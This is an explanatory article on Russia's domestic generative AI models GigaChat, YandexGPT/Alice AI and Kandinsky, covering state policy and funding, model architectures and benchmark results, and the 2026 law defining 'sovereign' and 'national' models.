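# Russia's sovereign generative AI: GigaChat, YandexGPT, Kandinsky and the federal project "Artificial Intelligence"

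## Why did the Russian state turn to home-made generative models, and what did its federal project pay for?

GigaChat, YandexGPT and Kandinsky are the best-known generative AI models from Russia. GigaChat and YandexGPT are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and can therefore answer questions, summarise and write. Kandinsky is an image generator, which learns from captioned pictures to produce new ones from written descriptions. Each model stores what it learns as numbers, often billions of them, called parameters or weights. People who have the weights can run the model on their own computers and alter it, while everyone else has to send every question to the owner's servers and loses access if the owner withdraws the service. Much of the Russian case for domestic models starts from this risk of losing access.

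### The two companies

Sber, formerly Sberbank, is Russia's largest bank and makes GigaChat and Kandinsky. The state holds 50 per cent plus one share through the National Wealth Fund, a reserve that the government fills from oil and gas income. German Gref, a former economy minister, runs the bank. Sber also organises AI Journey, the annual Moscow conference where President Vladimir Putin has given his main speeches on generative AI.

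Yandex is a private company that began as a search engine and now also runs taxi, delivery and cloud services. A Dutch holding company, Yandex N.V., owned it until July 2024, when a consortium of Russian investors, including Yandex managers and a fund linked to the oil producer Lukoil, finished buying the Russian business for about 475 billion roubles. The Dutch company kept several foreign businesses and renamed itself Nebius Group. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, the economist Aleksei Kiselev (2026) says the most successful Russian technology businesses now operate outside Russia. He includes Nebius among them, citing its multi-billion-dollar agreement to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. YandexGPT, which Yandex has offered under the name Alice AI since October 2025, belongs to the Russian business.

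### The policy before and after ChatGPT

Technological independence was official Russian policy well before chatbots attracted attention in Moscow. In October 2019 Putin approved a national AI strategy to 2030 by the decree *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019). One of its seven principles is "technological sovereignty", defined as the necessary degree of Russian self-reliance in AI, which the state should secure partly by preferring domestic technology. The rationale was commercial. According to the strategy, a handful of leading firms were raising barriers to keep their hold on the world market, and Russia would fall behind economically without competitive AI. The strategy listed the AI technologies of the time, such as computer vision, speech recognition and language processing.

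Putin's decree also gave the government until 15 December 2019 to add a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence" to the Digital Economy programme. A national project or programme is a multi-year state spending scheme, and a federal project is one part of it, with its own budget and targets. A government commission attached the project's founding document, *Паспорт федерального проекта "Искусственный интеллект"* (2020), to its minutes of 27 August 2020, eight months after the deadline.

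Russia's generative models came from companies. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Sber published version 2.1 of Kandinsky in early April 2023 and opened GigaChat to invited testers later that month. Yandex put YandexGPT into its voice assistant, Alice, in May. The state's concerns were still different when Putin signed a list of orders in January 2023, after the previous autumn's AI Journey conference. The list, *Перечень поручений по итогам конференции "Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта"* (2023), opens with orders on the use of AI and the supply of people who understand it. It requires firms receiving federal subsidies to use modern technology, including AI, and calls for changes to university and professional courses.

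A year later the emphasis had moved to large generative models. In January 2024 Putin told the government to provide for their development for key sectors of the economy and to include support for them in the next federal project, according to TASS's *Putin instructs to develop big generative AI models for economy*. In February 2024 he signed a revised strategy that added large generative models to its terms and aims. The new federal project started in 2025 as part of a new national project, "Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State", and runs to 2030. A law on large foundation models followed in July 2026, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

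### The reasons officials gave

The fear that foreign suppliers will cut Russia off is the easiest of the official reasons to check. On 26 November 2026 Putin said that Russia must not end up in that position with AI, the business daily Ведомости reported in *Что сказал Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026). Russia had already experienced something similar when many Western technology companies left after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT to users in Russia.

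But the sanctions that give Russia a reason to build its own models also make them harder to build. CEPA's *Russia's New Underpowered Weapon*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, lists a shortage of computing power and the flight of IT specialists among the obstacles Russian developers face. Kesarev's *AI Regulation in Russia* (2025), a note by a consultancy that advises companies on Russian policy, adds export restrictions, a sharp fall in venture investment and the restructuring of large technology firms. Owning the weights of a finished model protects Russia if a foreign company switches off its service, but training the next model still requires advanced chips from abroad.

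Putin has also made a cultural argument for domestic models, though he has asserted more than he has demonstrated. At AI Journey in November 2023 he said that Western search engines and generative models often work in a "very selective, biased manner" and sometimes "cancel Russian culture" (Newsday, 2023). He suggested that a model given a creative task may draw only on English-language data. This is a plausible account of how a model could neglect Russian books or films, and a developer could test it by comparing answers across languages. Putin also warned that AI built to Western standards could be "xenophobic", and he called for models rooted in Russia's "traditional culture", as Meduza's *'Cancellation in the digital space'* (2023) recounts. Adding more Russian text to the training data would address the complaint about neglect without requiring anyone to decide which values the model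 should express.

Two years later, in November 2025, Putin turned the cultural complaint into a claim about national security. He called ownership of generative AI a matter of national sovereignty, because language models spread information and so can shape the worldview of whole countries. "We cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems," he said, according to the TASS report *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*. In the same speech he asked for a national task force to coordinate work on domestic models, according to Bryanski's Reuters report, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (2025). But if a language model can shift what a nation believes, a Russian owner has that power over Russians just as a foreign owner would, so domestic ownership changes only who holds it.

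Defence is a further reason, and it leads to the strictest demands. According to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026), which drew on the Kremlin press service, Putin asked for the most sovereign products possible at a Kremlin meeting in April 2026. He wanted Russia to develop and train foundation models from start to finish without relying on foreign algorithm libraries. Libraries are the ready-made code engineers use to build and train models, so he was asking for much more than possession of the weights. Secrecy matters too, because text entered into a foreign chatbot goes to a foreign server, whereas a ministry or army unit that runs a model on its own machines keeps the text inside.

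At the conference of November 2026, Putin gave a broader economic reason. He said Russia was betting on sovereign foundation models because they allow it to move forward and to increase its technological, industrial and scientific potential (ПРАЙМ, *Россия делает ставку на суверенные фундаментальные модели ИИ, заявил Путин*, 2026). This is a common argument for AI, but it doesn't fully explain why the models should be Russian, since a factory or a hospital gains from a good model whoever trained it, as long as the supply is safe. The economic case therefore relies on the fear that Russia could lose access to foreign models.

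Putin made most of these speeches at Sber's events, and Sber stands to gain from a state preference for domestic models. President of Russia's *AI Journey international conference* (2024), the Kremlin's record of the 2024 event, describes him touring an exhibition on generative AI with Gref before the plenary session and watching a presentation at the GigaChat stand. This does not make the reasons false, but it does mean that the president has heard the case for domestic models from one of their makers year after year.

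### What the two federal projects paid for

The old federal project was small. According to the *National strategy* section of Russia's national AI portal, its budget was 24.1 billion roubles of state money and 5.1 billion from other sources. The state's part is about $280 million at the central bank's October 2026 rate of 85 roubles to the dollar, and averages about 6 billion roubles a year over the four years from 2021 to 2024. The Digital Economy programme as a whole had a planned budget of 731 billion roubles for 2019 to 2024, so AI received roughly 3 per cent of it.

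The project served a strategy that covered research, software, data, hardware, staff training and new regulation. It gave small companies grants to develop AI products and helped larger ones with pilot installations. It also funded new degree courses at universities and included competitions for students and programmers.

The research centres were the part of the federal project closest to the science behind language models. The government chose them in three rounds. In 2021 it selected six institutions: HSE University, ITMO University, Innopolis University, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, Skoltech and the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences. A second round in 2023 brought the number to twelve and leaned towards applications in particular industries, and a third followed in 2025. According to HSE, whose own centre took part, Deputy Prime Minister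 Dmitry Chernyshenko led a session on the centres' achievements at AI Journey, where he described support for research and development as a primary goal of the national strategy. The grants pay for methods, software and young researchers whom Sber or Yandex may later hire, but not for training a company's models.

The Ministry of Digital Development initially had far larger ambitions for the new federal project. In November 2023 it planned to spend 389 billion roubles on AI between 2025 and 2030, about 24 per cent of a national project of nearly 1.6 trillion. It budgeted separately for computing and cloud infrastructure (83 billion) and staff (112 billion). The ministry planned to distribute 55 per cent of the money as subsidies and the rest through contracts, transfers between budgets, grants and cheap loans. *Нацпроект Экономика данных* (Шуклин, 2024), a presentation for Russia's Big Data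 Association, sets out these figures.

In February 2024 Putin announced "at least 700 billion" roubles over six years for the entire national project, less than half of what the ministry had outlined. If AI had kept its share, it would have received about 170 billion, seven times the state money in the old project, but this is an estimate based on a superseded plan, not a budget figure. Шуклин noted that 700 billion was less than the 731 billion planned for Digital Economy, even before adjusting for inflation. The new project also had to cover satellites, microelectronics, city safety and health care. The most expensive single items in the ministry's plan were the state cloud platform GosTech, at 142 billion roubles, and digital infrastructure for schools, at 129 billion.

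The new project sets modest targets for Russia's place in the world. Kesarev describes its concept and indicators as "catch-up development" that emphasises human capital, education and the gradual introduction of AI into public administration and industry. Despite the speeches about sovereignty, this is a programme for spreading the use of AI and training people to work with it. Putin's order of January 2024 had also called for support for large generative models, and that support is the main difference in purpose from the project that began in 2021.

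### Who paid for the models

GigaChat, YandexGPT and the new Kandinsky were all public by the end of May 2023. Putin ordered federal support for large generative models eight months later, and the project that was to provide it began in 2025, so it cannot have paid for the first versions. The earlier project could have contributed, but its published total does not show how much, if anything, went to training a model at Sber or Yandex.

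The size of Sber and Yandex also suggests that they paid for their own models. The analytical company Smart Ranking put Yandex's 2024 revenue from AI at 500 billion roubles and Sber's at 400 billion, according to www1.ru's *Российский рынок ИИ в 2025 году может вырасти до 1,9 трлн рублей* (2025). Market participants called the estimate too high because AI is not the main business of the companies it covers. Even a tenth of the combined figure, 90 billion roubles in one year, is more than three times the state money in the old federal project over its whole life. Revenue shows what the companies could afford, but without figures for what they spent on training, the conclusion that they paid for their own models remains an inference from timing and size, though a strong one.

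Sber's money is also harder to separate from public money than Yandex's. The state owns half the bank, so it would have received half of every rouble that Sber spends on GigaChat instead of paying out as a dividend. No federal project records this as support, but in this way the Russian public bears part of the cost of GigaChat and Kandinsky, and none of the cost of YandexGPT.

Indirect help is easier to document. The research centres and degree courses enlarge the pool of specialists, and the January 2023 rule on subsidies pushes firms towards buying AI of some kind. The state is also a customer, and Kiselev calls GigaChat a niche product for the domestic market, "particularly the state sector". In July 2026 the office that serves the Russian cabinet was preparing to introduce 40 AI services, according to the Ведомости article *Правительство будет использовать 40 ИИ-сервисов* (2026). An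 assured buyer can help a developer more than a grant, since it brings income every year and real documents to work on. But state backing does not guarantee success. Kiselev notes that shares in VK, which runs the Russian social network of the same name, lost more than 80 per cent of their value in five years despite state support. He blames Russia's technological lag on weak institutions, including poorly protected property rights and the absence of political competition.

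At the end of 2026, more than three years after GigaChat appeared, the state was still working out how to support computing. In his November speech, Putin proposed a public-private partnership system to build data centres quickly and suggested that smartphones should show a window for choosing an AI application, Ведомости reported. He also told the government and business to propose ways to develop sovereign AI, according to РИА Новости's *Путин поручил бизнесу предложить возможности для развития суверенного ИИ* (2026).

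### The plan to create a market

The most ambitious form of indirect help is a national plan for adopting AI. Putin asked for it in November 2025, in the speech about dependence on foreign systems. The government and regional leaders were to plan how to introduce generative AI nationally, by industry and by region, with products based on it in all key industries by 2030. Putin said the plan would be the main tool for creating demand for national foundation models and would in effect create "an entire market", according to NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*.

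Officials were drafting it by June 2026. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who oversees the federal project, told a State Council commission on 24 June that 20 federal bodies together already had nearly 200 AI targets covering 13 sectors, according to IIS (2026), a Russian institute for the study of the information society. In August the government named education and public services as the first fields for "sovereign" and "national" models, two categories from the new law (Ведомости, *В РФ определили первые отрасли для приоритетного внедрения суверенных ИИ-моделей*, 2026). Schools and government websites reach almost every household, so the choice gives domestic developers a very large audience, whichever models people choose to use at home.

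The plan has fallen behind schedule. On 8 October Grigorenko expected the government to adopt it, with about 170 measures, by the end of that month, according to Ведомости's *Григоренко* (2026). On 24 November Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin announced only that a draft was ready. In the remarks carried by РИА Новости in *В России подготовили проект национального плана внедрения ИИ в экономику* (2026), he promised better goods and services and lower costs but did not name a sum of money or a model. Two days later Putin proposed approving a national action plan and extending the AI strategy to 2036, as Век reported in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ и утвердить план действий* (2026).

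## How were GigaChat, YandexGPT and Kandinsky built, and how well do they perform?

The government's plan to spread AI through schools, ministries and industry depends on capable Russian models. Sber trains GigaChat itself, using design ideas from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and releases the weights of its largest versions for free. Yandex built its main Alice AI model on weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. Kandinsky is the oldest of the three, dating back to 2022.

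### How GigaChat works

*GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by Sber's GigaChat team, gives the fullest account of GigaChat's design. It mainly describes an open mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 3.3 billion of its 20 billion parameters at a time.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. A "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. In a mixture of experts, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and uses only the highest scorers. GigaChat's open model has 64 experts that the router chooses among and two more that process every token. The experts specialise during training, without being assigned subjects. In the team's experiments, the model trained twice as fast as dense models of similar size and answered with 40 per cent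 less delay. The design reduces computation but not memory use, because all 20 billion parameters must stay loaded in case the router chooses any of the experts for the next token.

The team also made its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the letter sequences that occur together most often. If most of its sample text is English, its vocabulary will contain whole English words, but it will split Russian words into fragments. A Russian sentence then needs more tokens, which takes more computation and fills more of the limited space the model has for text. The GigaChat team trained more than a hundred candidate tokenizers on different mixtures of Russian, English, other languages and program code to find the one with the longest average token.

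The training text was mostly foreign. The web portion contained 4.4 trillion tokens, of which 63.76 per cent were English and 26.49 per cent, or more than a trillion tokens, were Russian. Nearly all the rest was Portuguese and Arabic. Books and academic articles added 630 billion tokens and program code 230 billion. The team repeated the code more than five times in training. It also generated a small set of artificial mathematics and programming problems and used them about nine times. Putin's complaint that foreign models may draw only on English-language data also applies, in a weaker form, to GigaChat, which was trained on more than twice as much English as Russian text from the web.

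After this stage a model can continue a text but is not yet a useful assistant. Professional trainers wrote and graded dialogues for GigaChat to imitate, and the open model learned from about 250,000 examples. For version 1.5 the team added direct preference optimisation, or DPO, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, whose main part is:

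loss = −log σ(a × good − b × bad)

Here "good" is the logarithm of how much more likely the preferred answer has become since the stage began, "bad" is the same measure for the rejected answer, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Standard DPO uses the same value for a and b, so the loss falls whenever the gap between the two answers widens, even if both become less likely. The team blamed this for invented facts and unstable training, so it set a and b separately to put more weight on making the preferred answer more likely, and added another term to stabilize training.

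Version 1.5 followed instructions slightly better than its predecessor, scoring 0.433 against 0.411 on the IFEval test, but its score on hard mathematics fell from 0.462 to 0.393. The team's own results only partly support its description of its open models as comparable to the best of their size. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, version 1.5 scored 0.378 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored 0.854. GigaChat was well ahead on RuBQ, which tests factual knowledge in Russian, with 0.688 against Qwen's 0.373.

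### Larger versions and DeepSeek's designs

Sber has since moved to far larger models. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, from March 2026, has 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active for each token. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra followed in July with 432 billion, 28 billion of them active. GigaChat 4, released on 26 November, has 708 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion at a time, according to Antipov (2026) in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*. Its router picks eight of 256 experts, and one more is always active. Sber also raised the planned amount of training text from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion, drawn from web pages, code, electronic documents and mathematical problems. The languages include Chinese, Arabic and those of Russia's minorities.

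All three come under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model. Sber released a smaller GigaChat 4, with 37 billion parameters, under a stricter, non-commercial licence for individuals (Faisal, 2026, *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*). US sanctions on the bank further narrow the audience for both.

Sber's GigaChat models draw on DeepSeek's work. In the repository for *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct*, which Sber published under the name ai-sage, the program files that define the network carry DeepSeek's name. Sber's description of *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* lists multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving method that DeepSeek introduced, and refers users to DeepSeek's guide for running the model.

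DeepSeek has published the design of its networks, so anyone can train a network of the same design from random starting weights, without using DeepSeek's. According to AI-Radar's summary of the 3.1 announcement, Sber said it had trained those models from scratch with its own data and computers, and that they were not an adapted DeepSeek model. Outsiders can test this claim by comparing the models' public weights with DeepSeek's. For GigaChat 3.5 and 4, Sber also published intermediate snapshots from training, which are better evidence than a statement, especially if the earliest were taken when the model still performed poorly.

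Sber's engineers have since added more of their own work. In standard attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, the stored record grows with every token. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* describes a hybrid in which some layers keep the full record and the others keep a running summary of fixed size. The new model needs about a quarter of the memory per token and generates text about 20 per cent faster. By the time Sber showed it in Shanghai that July, the speed claim had grown to "four times faster" for long texts, according to *More Than Just a Prototype* (2026) by the AI Alliance, an association of Russian technology companies.

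GigaChat 4 keeps the hybrid design, with 48 summary layers and 16 that use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which picks out the most relevant earlier passages. It can take in just over a million tokens at once, four times as many as GigaChat 3.5. Sber also built it for long tasks, and told CNews (*Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4*, 2026) that with the right software around it, the model can plan, run code, check the result and correct errors for several hours in the background.

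### YandexGPT and Alice AI

Yandex released an open language model, YaLM, in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. It introduced YandexGPT in May 2023 and a second version that September. YandexGPT 4 followed in October 2024 in Pro and cheaper Lite versions, and Yandex said both could handle up to four times more text than before, about 60 pages. Yandex released version 5 in February 2025 and YandexGPT 5.1 Pro in August. In October it introduced the Alice AI family, which consists of a language model, a model that interprets images, and an image generator.

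Yandex trained YandexGPT 5 Lite, which has eight billion parameters, from scratch and published the weights under its own licence. For the stronger YandexGPT 5 Pro, it started with weights from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Alice AI LLM, the language model at the centre of the new family, also began with existing weights, those of Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, according to the technical report Yandex published in December 2025.

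A developer who starts this way skips the longest and most expensive stage. The network has already learned grammar, facts and programming, and further training on the developer's own data shifts it towards Russian and the behaviour the developer wants. Many firms do this, and Qwen's licence allows it. The drawback is that Alibaba has not released the text it used to train Qwen, so Yandex can't list all of Alice AI LLM's training data or repeat the whole training process.

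*GigaChat Family*, a paper by Sber's engineers, had earlier criticised YandexGPT for a lack of transparency about its training methods and architecture. Sber is a competitor, but the criticism was fair for the first four generations, which Yandex offered through its own services and cloud without publishing the weights. The December 2025 report disclosed much more. Even so, when Sber's first deputy chairman, Alexander Vedyakhin, cited Alice AI as an example of Russia's "sovereign AI" in July 2026, he did not mention Qwen (AI Alliance, 2026).

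In September 2026 Yandex released two models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. One is the base of the system that writes quick answers in Yandex's search engine. It has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 600 million for each token, which keeps costs down when millions of people search. The other, Alice AI Foundation, has about 80 billion parameters, with three billion active. Yandex presented it as an experimental step towards a sovereign language model. It is much smaller than the Qwen model inside Alice AI LLM, and it is a base model that has not been tuned to act as an assistant.

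### Kandinsky and the change from diffusion to flow matching

Sber's Kandinsky Lab traces its models' history in the paper *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025). The first Kandinsky, released in June 2022, had 12 billion parameters and was trained on 120 million captioned images. It generated an image one piece at a time, much as a language model generates text, and its images were 256 by 256 pixels.

Kandinsky 2.0 switched to diffusion in November 2022. To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to a picture in steps until nothing recognisable remains, and the network learns to estimate the noise at each step. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A separate text model turns the user's request into numbers that guide this process. Version 2.0 accepted requests in 101 languages.

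The diffusion versions of Kandinsky improved quickly. Kandinsky 2.1, released in April 2023, beat OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a standard measure that compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs. Version 2.2 raised the resolution to 1,024 pixels that July. Kandinsky 3.0 came out in November 2023 with 11.9 billion parameters and a companion model for video, and version 3.1 improved the depiction of Russian culture in April 2024. Kandinsky 4.0, released in December 2024, replaced the older network with a transformer, the type used in language models, and could make 12-second videos.

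Kandinsky 5.0 came out in November 2025 and was the first of the family to use flow matching. Here the network learns which way to move from noise to picture. In the simplest form, training mixes the two in a proportion t:

mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × picture

The correct direction is then always the picture minus the noise, and the network learns to predict it from the mixture and the caption. Generation starts at t = 0 and follows the predicted direction to t = 1. Diffusion models often take a more curved path and need more steps to follow it accurately.

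Kandinsky 5.0 consists of six models. Two create and edit images and have six billion parameters each. The other four make videos of up to ten seconds from text or a starting image; two of them have two billion parameters each and two have 19 billion. The lab also trained faster versions of the video models that need 16 passes through the network instead of 100. It released the code and the weights, including those from several stages of training.

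The main training set contained more than 500 million images from open collections such as LAION and COYO and from large online image libraries. The lab removed small pictures, near-duplicates and images with watermarks or too much text. It also assembled a separate "Russian cultural code" collection to improve how the video models depict Russian subjects. But Kandinsky relies on foreign models to process prompts. Version 3.0 used Google's FLAN-UL2, and version 5.0 uses Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and OpenAI's CLIP.

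Kandinsky Lab ran its own comparison with rival models, including Alibaba's open video model Wan 2.2. People saw two results for the same prompt and chose the better one. The lab reported better video quality than the rivals it tested. The prompts came from MovieGen, a set compiled by Meta, which made it harder to pick flattering examples, but the lab still chose the rivals and organised the judging.

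### Results in Russian

MERA, a collection of tests in reading, logic, arithmetic, general knowledge and ethics, has been the usual benchmark for Russian-language models. The AI Alliance launched it. Yandex is a member of the Alliance and Vedyakhin of Sber chairs its supervisory board, but *Find a benchmark*, on MERA's website, describes MERA as independent.

In March 2025 GigaChat 2 MAX, then Sber's best model, scored 0.670 on MERA, compared with 0.682 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.677 for DeepSeek V3, 0.642 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.852 for the human baseline. GigaChat did better than all three other models on questions from Russia's school-leaving exam, but much worse than Claude at working out what a pronoun refers to. These results count against the view of a columnist in The Moscow Times (2025), who two months earlier had seen little sign that non-American models could deliver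 what Putin wanted, "even in Russian". This evidence covers only the kinds of short questions in MERA.

A year later GigaChat 3.1 Ultra reached 0.712 and took 22nd place, according to MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026). In Sber's own tests, the next version, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, fell to 67.3 on MERA's hundred-point scale, although its average over 15 tests, including MERA, rose from 46.2 to 60.1. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 61.7, less than the older DeepSeek V3 had scored in 2025. These lower scores for stronger models suggest that MERA had stopped tracking general ability, or that scores depended heavily on how each team ran the test. In its March entry, for example, Sber told the model to give only the answer, which left no room for written reasoning.

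The Alliance replaced the test in September 2026 because, according to MERA (2026), the best models now matched or beat people on several of the old tasks and their scores had become too close together. The new version has 12 sets of questions, all kept secret so that developers can't train on them. They cover Russian humour, regional words and slang, as well as logic and the use of software tools. The score in each category is a geometric mean, found by multiplying the results together and taking a root, so one very poor result pulls the whole score down.

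Most published comparisons of Alice AI come from Yandex. In May 2026 the company said that Alice AI LLM Flash, a model for business documents, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in 56 per cent of cases overall and in 73 per cent of dialogues, as www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026) reported. Both are small, low-cost models, so the result is weak evidence of how Yandex's best model compares with OpenAI's best.

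### How far behind are the Russian models?

Sber published a wide range of results with GigaChat 4, and they are uneven. The percentages below are from its technical report, as Antipov and Faisal report them.

| Test | GigaChat 4 | Foreign models |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 71.26 | Mistral Large 4: 77.78; GLM-5.3: 71.67; DeepSeek 4.1: 61.80 |
| DeepSWE (long software projects) | 35.40 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 74.34 |
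| HLE (very hard academic questions) | 23.91 | DeepSeek 4.1: 43.42 |

Faisal points out that Sber left out some of the strongest open models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8. GigaChat 4 scored 80.89 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model repairs real software faults, against 64.70 per cent for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra. But in July Sber had reported a score of 42.6 per cent for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra on the same test. The 22-point gap between Sber's two figures for the same model shows how much the result depends on the software around the model and the time it is allowed.

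Russian officials and executives prefer to express the gap in months. Digital minister Maksut Shadaev put it at six to eight months on 26 November 2026, according to *Шадаев* (2026) in the magazine Профиль. Two weeks earlier, the magazine's *Шадаев заявил о "супердинамике" внедрения ИИ в России* (2026) had reported an estimate of six to twelve months. Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sber, told Вести in October 2026 that the gap was about six months with the Chinese models and perhaps twelve with the best American ones.

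The dates when foreign models reached the same scores provide a rough check on Frolov's figures. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, released in July 2026, averaged 60.1 on Sber's 15 tests, almost level with the 61.0 of DeepSeek V3.2, which came out seven months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified in November 2025, a year before GigaChat 4 did. The lag is longer on hard academic questions, since OpenAI's GPT-5 had already scored about 25 per cent on HLE in August 2025. The developers did not all test under the same conditions, and SWE-bench Verified is public, so developers of later models have had more time to prepare for it. With those reservations, the minister's estimate of six to eight months fairly describes the lag behind DeepSeek but is too short for the lag behind the American leaders.

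The people who build the models disagree about how the gap will change. In July, Vedyakhin told an interviewer in China, "We are not playing catch-up." By September, his chief executive, German Gref, was saying that Russian models were about half a year behind the Chinese ones and that the gap might persist, Life.ru reported in *Греф* (2026). Alexander Krainov, who directs AI development at Yandex, expected unequal access to computing power to leave Russia further behind, according to BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»* (2026).

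## What makes a model "sovereign" in Russian law, and do these models qualify?

Federal Law No. 243-FZ, "On Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies", gives Russian developers advantages if their models meet its conditions. These could help models that trail their best foreign rivals by half a year or more, which will struggle to win customers on quality alone. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill in its first reading on 7 July 2026 and in its second and third on 8 July, according to Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026). Putin signed it on 26 July. The general provisions took effect on 1 September, and the rules on the status of models take effect on 1 March 2027.

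The law covers large foundation models, which it defines as AI programs with at least one billion parameters that can be used for many different tasks and as a base for other software. GigaChat and Alice AI easily meet this definition. Kandinsky 5.0 has enough parameters, but it only makes and edits images and video, so officials could argue about whether its tasks are varied enough. The law's labelling rules refer to large foundation models that produce audio and video, which suggests that its drafters meant to include generators like Kandinsky.

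### Sovereign and national models

The law creates two statuses, sovereign and national. A sovereign model is one whose Russian developer can independently reproduce its entire development, including training. A national model also comes from a Russian developer but may contain openly licensed foreign components. Both must comply with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" (traditional values for short). The table draws on two law firms' guides, Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) and Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

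| Condition | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A Russian company that carries out every stage of development | A Russian company that sets and changes the model's essential characteristics |
| Control of votes | Over 50%, held by Russian public authorities or by Russians with no other citizenship, directly or through companies they control | The same |
| Reproducibility | The developer can repeat the whole process, including training | Not required |
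| Foreign components | No provision for them | Allowed under an open-source licence, including other large models |
| Data centres | In Russia and owned by a Russian company | The same |
| Values check | Compliance with Russian law and traditional values | The same |

The two differ mainly in where training begins. According to Denuo, a sovereign model's developer must be able to reproduce even the "matrix of initial coefficients", meaning the starting weights. A Russian company could keep a copy of Qwen's weights and repeat its own later training, but it would still not have carried out every stage itself.

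Accounts differ on how strict the sovereign status is. Meduza says it requires "exclusively Russian components", and Digital Minister Maksut Shadaev also says that a sovereign model has no borrowed components. The law firms describe a test of who did the work and whether they can repeat it. GigaChat and almost any other modern language model would fail if officials counted a published network design or a foreign software library as a borrowed component. Shadaev expects several models to qualify, so his ministry presumably does not intend to read the rule that literally.

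Sber passes the ownership test by a single share. Yandex's position depends on the citizenship of the people behind the consortium that bought it in 2024. Denuo points out that the threshold would also let a foreign partner hold a minority stake in a joint venture whose model later receives either status.

### From the March draft to the July law

The Ministry of Digital Development published the first draft on 18 March 2026 and took comments until 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It was a much broader bill, meant to regulate AI as a whole. Sovereign and national models would have had to be created entirely in Russia by Russian citizens and companies, using data from Russian sources, as www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* (2026) reported. A third category, "trusted" models, would have covered systems that passed an inspection by bodies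 including the Federal Security Service (FSB). Only trusted models could have been used in the public sector and in critical infrastructure.

Some of the country's largest companies objected, including the oil producer Rosneft, the electricity grid operator Rosseti, the mobile operator MegaFon, the online retailer Wildberries and the advertising company Russ. Together with industry associations, they warned that the rules would raise the cost of introducing AI by 20 to 40 per cent and double the time needed to bring products to market, according to Antipov, who drew on reporting by the business outlet RBC. They argued that all Russian AI products use foreign components and open datasets, and that too little Russian text is freely available.

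The cost estimate came from companies with an interest in looser rules, but GigaChat's training text supports their point about data. That text is mostly English, so a rule allowing only Russian data would have disqualified the model most likely to become sovereign.

According to Denuo, the Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, which advises Putin on civil law, also objected to the draft, saying that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright.

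The government scaled back the bill in two steps. By May it had removed the limits on training data, as National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported, but had kept the provisions on trusted models. That version would also have let the government, with the central bank's agreement, require banks to use domestic models in certain cases. In June the government cut the bill from 21 articles to 13 and narrowed it to large foundation models. It dropped trusted models, compulsory labelling of AI-generated content, the rule that only Russian citizens could develop the models, and the detailed rules on liability. It also changed the bill's title to refer to supporting AI instead of regulating it.

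According to Antipov, the June draft also omits the earlier measures to support data centres. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's purpose, since Russian developers' greatest shortage is computing power.

The final law leaves much to the government. Developers of sovereign and national models must keep them secure, set rules for their use and maintain technical documentation. The law makes developers liable for violations, but the authorities have yet to specify the penalties, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

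### Limits on foreign models

The March draft provided for a ban on cross-border AI, meaning services that foreign companies run from abroad. CNews reported that in June the government dropped the ban and also decided against requiring domestic models in every information system in the country. The law instead lets the government name cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. Parliament has therefore left ministers to decide where foreign models are barred, and they can tighten or loosen those restrictions without another law.

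When the bill reached the Duma in June, the office of Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko expected these models to be used mainly in important critical infrastructure. On 26 November Shadaev gave a longer list of fields: education, health care, public administration, and the computer systems on which critical industries depend. According to Interfax, he wants to make sovereign or national models compulsory in these fields, with a few exceptions. Organisations using a sovereign model could still run an open foreign one alongside it.

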